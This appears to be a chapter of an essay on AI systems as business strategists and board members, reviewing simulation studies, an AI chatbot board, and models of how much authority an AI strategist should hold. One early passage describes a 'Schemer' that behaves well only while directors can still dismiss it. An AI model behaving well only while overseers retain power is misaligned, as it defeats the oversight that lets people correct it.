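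Boards may still give too much weight to how a candidate comes across. In *Are CEOs Different?*, Kaplan and Sorensen (2021) analysed 2,603 detailed assessments of candidates for top jobs and found that boards were more likely to hire those with greater general ability and better interpersonal skills. But when Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen studied companies bought or funded by private investors, later performance was associated with general ability and with skill at getting things done, a skill their analysis contrasted with interpersonal skill. Charm is easy to observe in an interview, and candidates have good reason to practise it.

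The board's greatest advantage over the child is that it can approve part of a plan, wait for results and dismiss the chief executive if something looks wrong. A Schemer therefore has to keep behaving well for as long as the directors keep that power. Some companies, including Google and Facebook, have given much of it away by issuing shares with extra votes, often ten per share, mainly to their managers. Directors who try to dismiss a chief executive with enough of these shares may lose their own seats first.

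## AI systems as strategists and board advisers

A board could watch an AI system run a simulated company hundreds of times, through slumps and price wars, before trusting it with a real one. This would build a record faster than a chief executive can, since theirs grows by only one year at a time. The record is useful only if success in the simulation predicts success in a real company, and the scores depend heavily on what the simulation's designers chose to reward.

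### A car company with a virtual board

From February to July 2024, 344 people played a business game based on data from the American car industry, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). They were students at Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank. Each round represented a year and offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. A virtual board set targets and could fire players, who aimed to keep the job for as long as possible while maximizing the company's value.

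The researchers then gave the game to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and compared it with the two best students and two executives. In their article, reposted on The Lowdown Blog, they report that GPT-4o beat these players on nearly every measure, including market share and profitability. But the virtual board fired it sooner than the students. The game included a collapse in demand and prices like the one during the Covid-19 pandemic, and GPT-4o had been pursuing growth and profit too aggressively to cope with it. The two students had avoided rigid contracts, kept stocks low and expanded cautiously. The executives made the same mistake and also lost their jobs sooner than the students.

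The researchers conclude that people are better at preparing for shocks, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two students were the best of a large group. If 2 per cent of 300 students happened to be holding little stock when demand collapsed, six would have come through well without any foresight, and the top two could easily have been among them. A fairer test would have run GPT-4o a few hundred times as well and compared the best of each, or the averages. One of the researchers, Hamza Mudassir, also founded the company that designed the game and hopes to sell similar simulations.

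The result still contains a warning for directors who judge by profits. Until the shock, they would have had every reason to prefer GPT-4o.

### Newer models and other businesses

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested 34 language models on a business school teaching game. The player manages a battery manufacturer for eight years. About 80 per cent of its revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from supercapacitors, a newer technology with few customers. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget of at most 3 per cent of forecast revenue. The player loses the job if sales fall 50 per cent short of the forecast in a single year, or if the company makes a loss three years running.

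Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old batteries whatever the player does. Supercapacitors need several years of research to become attractive, and then sales can grow very fast. A player who ignores them can make good profits and still finish with a weaker company than at the start, while one who invests too much too early runs out of money.

OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the average of 249 MBA students. The newer GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored below that average. The newer models tended to make high profits from the old batteries and invest too little in supercapacitors.

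Whether this makes them worse strategists depends partly on the scoring. The score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and supercapacitor revenue in the final year, each rescaled so that the best run gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Suppose one model scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on these measures, respectively, and another scores 0.6 on all three. The first averages 0.5 and the second 0.6. If profit counted for half the score and the other measures for a quarter each, the two models would tie at 0.6. The two revenue measures also had a correlation of 0.76 among the language models, so the score rewards growth more than the equal weights suggest.

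Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the weights matter. The game doesn't tell students which result to maximise, and if the models had to guess too, the newer ones may simply have guessed differently. A board could avoid this problem by stating how much profit it would give up for growth, which directors can decide without knowing anything about batteries. The newest models in the study came out in late 2025, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

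Other tests have used much smaller businesses. In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine for months. The best models sometimes earned more than a human player, but every model failed in some runs, for example because it treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. The same year, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. A second trial with newer models and stricter procedures went better.

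Anyone could see what had gone wrong in the shop by comparing what Claude paid for a cube with what it charged, but mistakes in a large company's strategy are much harder to see. Stadler and Reeves (2025), in *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, add that executives outside the laboratory face shifting problems, often with missing or inaccurate data. In the battery game, by contrast, somebody had already narrowed the choice to two technologies.

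### A board made of chatbots

Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, compared six boards of human executives with one board of AI chatbots. All seven discussed the same business case. The chatbots followed standard board procedure and talked to one another without human help, using a memory system to keep track, according to the abstract of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*

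*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) reports that independent human experts and AI assessors both rated the meetings on eight criteria: the quality of the decisions, how practical they were, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of exploration and the chair's performance. The AI board did better on almost all of them. It cited figures from the board papers, sorted out discrepancies and turned its choices into specific actions. The human boards often seemed not to have read the papers closely, and they "hesitated and circled around options without landing on a clear strategy". However, the assessors found the chatbots weak on the informal and personal side of a board's work.

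None of these criteria measures whether a decision would have worked. The assessors' comments suggest that "decision quality" largely meant how clear and definite the decision was. Clarity is useful, but a board that rightly hesitates because the evidence is poor could lose marks for it. Language models are also very good at producing orderly discussions with action points. AI assessors may be biased towards the same style, so the human experts' ratings are stronger evidence.

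There was also only one AI board. If it had been no better than the others, it would still have had a one in seven chance of coming first on any given criterion. Doing well on several criteria adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same people rated the same meeting on all of them.

The article also cites a poll in which 94 per cent of 500 chief executives thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. A chief executive could hold this view while thinking that AI could give better advice than only the weakest director.

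Stanislav Shekshnia, one of the lead researchers, described more modest uses to Stern. An AI could summarise the papers for a meeting, alert the chair when someone has talked for too long, or work out alternatives when managers have proposed only one plan. Alternatives would be especially useful to a board like Trans Union's, which saw one buyer and one price, because directors could ask why the managers had rejected them. Summaries are riskier because a director who reads only the summary can't notice what it leaves out, like the music collection in Yudkowsky's example of the burning house.

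### How much authority an AI strategist needs

Even excellent advice has no effect unless people act on it. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) models the difference between ordering managers to follow a strategy and persuading them to. Gans calls the paper a thought experiment and admits that its starting assumption is a caricature. It assumes that AI is better where data is plentiful and humans are better where a decision calls for judgement.

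In the model, a company has several decisions to make, and a manager is responsible for each. A decision earns more if it is right in itself, and the company also gains if its decisions fit together. A strategist studies one decision, forms a view, and imposes it if they have formal control. Otherwise, the strategist announces the view, and the manager either follows it or acts on their own opinion. Gans calls the probability that the manager follows it "agreement".

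Control makes a difference only when the manager would have disagreed. Leaving aside how well decisions fit together, it therefore changes the chance of a right decision by

(1 − agreement) × (strategist's accuracy − manager's accuracy).

Gans gives invented figures for two decisions, one about a supply chain, where data is plentiful, and one about entering a new market, where it is scarce. They produce these results:

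| Decision and strategist | Strategist is right | Manager is right | Manager follows advice | Right decision without control | Gain from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, AI | 90% | 80% | 85% | 88.5% | +1.5 points |
| Supply chain, human | 75% | 80% | 70% | 76.5% | −1.5 points |
| New market, AI | 70% | 60% | 40% | 64% | +6 points |
| New market, human | 80% | 60% | 80% | 76% | +4 points |

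Gans's main result is that an AI needs the least formal control where people trust its analysis most. Giving the AI authority over the supply chain makes little difference because managers would mostly follow its recommendations anyway. It makes more difference in the new market, where they often ignore them.

(Gans's own formula gives different numbers, partly because it values advice that a manager follows by the manager's confidence and not the strategist's. One of his figures is also a slip, since 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 is 0.32, not 0.16, but correcting it doesn't change his conclusion.)

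Gans adds that with very little data, an AI has nothing useful to impose, so giving it control is worth most when it has a moderate amount. Suppose managers are right 60 per cent of the time. Giving control to an AI that is also right 60 per cent of the time gains nothing. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time and persuades managers half the time, control gains 7.5 percentage points. If it is right 90 per cent of the time and persuades them 95 per cent of the time, control gains only 1.5 points. Gans suggests giving AI formal authority under human oversight in the middle range, then reducing that authority as managers come to trust the system.

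The model uses a single number for how confident the strategist is and how often it is right, but the two can differ. The Go program KataGo was more than 99 per cent confident in games it was about to lose. A board that doesn't know how accurate its AI is can't tell whether managers who resist the AI's advice are stubborn or have noticed a mistake. It would be giving the AI power over those managers just when their doubts might be most useful.

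Explanations can also increase agreement without improving accuracy, because they sometimes lead people to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. If managers almost always follow a persuasive but unreliable AI, limiting it to a purely advisory role does very little to protect the company, and the board may overestimate how safe that arrangement is.

Gans offers no data. A company could test the main result by recording what managers plan to do before they see the AI's advice, then making the advice binding for a random sample of decisions. This is feasible for stock levels, which involve thousands of decisions, but hardly for entering new markets.

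### A chief executive with a private adviser

Gans's strategist announces its views to the company, whereas Ferreira and Li's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2025) considers an AI that only the chief executive consults. Directors have two jobs, advising the chief executive and replacing a bad one, which conflict because an executive who asks for help reveals that she needs it.

The figures below come from the paper's numerical example, scaled so that a successful deal earns the company $100 million. The chief executive first has to find a deal, which takes effort equivalent to $2 million. She has a one in two chance of assessing it correctly, and she learns whether she was right. If she was wrong, she can ask the directors, who succeed 60 per cent of the time. But a chief executive who fails once has a one in three chance of solving the next problem alone, compared with one in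 two for a newcomer. A tough board will therefore replace her. Keeping the job is worth $4.8 million to her, apart from her pay.

The shareholders choose how independent the board is, and a more independent board is more likely to be tough. Suppose she gets a bonus of $4 million if the deal succeeds, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the board is tough. Asking for help is worth

0.6 × 4 + 0.5 × 4.8 = $4.8 million

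to her. If she says nothing, she loses the bonus but certainly keeps the job, which is also worth $4.8 million. She is just willing to ask.

Now give her an AI that can solve a fifth of the problems she can't. Saying nothing is worth

0.2 × 4 + 4.8 = $5.6 million,

so she stops asking, although the directors are three times as likely to get the deal right. To get her to talk to them again, the shareholders choose a friendlier board. Her job is then safer, so looking for deals is less of a risk to her, and a smaller bonus is enough to make her do it.

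| Chief executive's AI | Bonus | Chance that the board is tough | Chance that she loses the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0m | 50% | 25% |
| Solves a fifth of the problems she can't | $3.3m | 28% | 14% |
| Also raises her own success rate to two-thirds | $2.7m | 23% | 8% |

After these changes, the chief executive still consults the board whenever she is stuck. The AI affects the company because she could use it instead of the directors, even though she doesn't. An AI that solves problems for her makes the company worse off, because the company keeps weak chief executives more often. An AI that improves her own assessments raises profits by more than the company loses from keeping weak chief executives. She gains nothing overall in either case, because her lower pay cancels out the value of a safer job.

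Directors can use AI too, but it would have to help them a great deal before the chief executive would confide in them again. With the bonus at $3.3 million and a 50 per cent chance that the board is tough, it would have to raise the directors' success rate from 60 to 92 per cent. Ferreira and Li also find that AI makes no difference if it helps directors discover her problems on their own, because she is already telling them.

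The result assumes that she can use the AI without anyone knowing and that the company can't stop her. It also assumes that the company can't offer a large payment on dismissal, which would let her admit failure without losing by it. Finally, it assumes that the directors give better advice than the AI. If the AI's advice becomes better than theirs, she has no reason to consult them, however friendly the board is.

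These directors also differ from lay judges because they can assess a deal better than the chief executive can once they hear about it. The model therefore explains why a board might never hear about a problem, but not what the board should do with a recommendation it can't follow. Both problems could easily occur if a chief executive presents a private AI's strategy as her own. The directors would then be judging her track record and interests when they should be asking about the AI's.

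Ferreira and Li predict that as chief executives take up AI, boards will become less independent, dismiss chief executives less often and give them less incentive pay. This is hard to test because companies that adopt AI usually also change in other ways. Researchers would need something that affected chief executives' use of AI but not the rest of the business. They would also need a good measure of how tough a board is, since a director with no formal ties to the company can still be the chief executive's friend.

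Some evidence supports part of the mechanism. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues in which people who could see an AI's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions, were right less often and felt more confident. That would also keep a chief executive from asking the board for help, but because of overconfidence rather than fear of dismissal.

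### Votes, advice and delegated decisions

In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, announced that it had appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting member of its board, according to Yakubovich and colleagues. A single vote may carry little power, because on a board of nine it decides the result only when the other eight members split evenly. If those eight voted at random, they would split evenly 27 per cent of the time, and real directors do so less often because they agree far more than random voters would. The appointment alone does not show that the fund has accepted a strategy its directors couldn't check. Judging whether it is more than publicity would require knowing how SKAI has voted, whether its vote has ever changed a decision, and whether the other directors could examine its reasons.

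Business Chief's *Can AI Really Create the Perfect Board of Directors?* describes how executives at the software company Markup AI used AI to create a "fantasy board" of famous people, including Taylor Swift and Oprah Winfrey, because the real board was limited to the experience of five members. An AI wrote a 5,000-word profile of each person so that the simulated directors would react as the real people might. This gives the executives more opinions to consider, but they still make the decisions.

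Many boards, especially at larger companies, are not ready to commit fully to AI, Megan Pantelides of the consultancy Board Intelligence told Stern. One reason is that directors might use it in ways that expose confidential information. Another is that if an AI records every remark in a meeting, people who sue the directors may be able to obtain the recording. Directors also remain legally responsible for exercising their own judgement.

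Ferreira and Li report that AI agents already process insurance claims, manage stock and trade in financial markets, but that companies rarely let them analyse complex business decisions on their own. In a 2025 survey they cite, even among the most advanced adopters, only 54 per cent were pursuing uses in which AI both decides and acts.

An insurer can check an AI's claims decisions without following its reasoning. If the AI settles 5 per cent of claims wrongly, a random sample of 60 will contain at least one mistake about 95 per cent of the time, and an experienced claims handler can recognise it. This method doesn't work for an AI's advice on mergers, because no board has 60 comparable mergers to sample.
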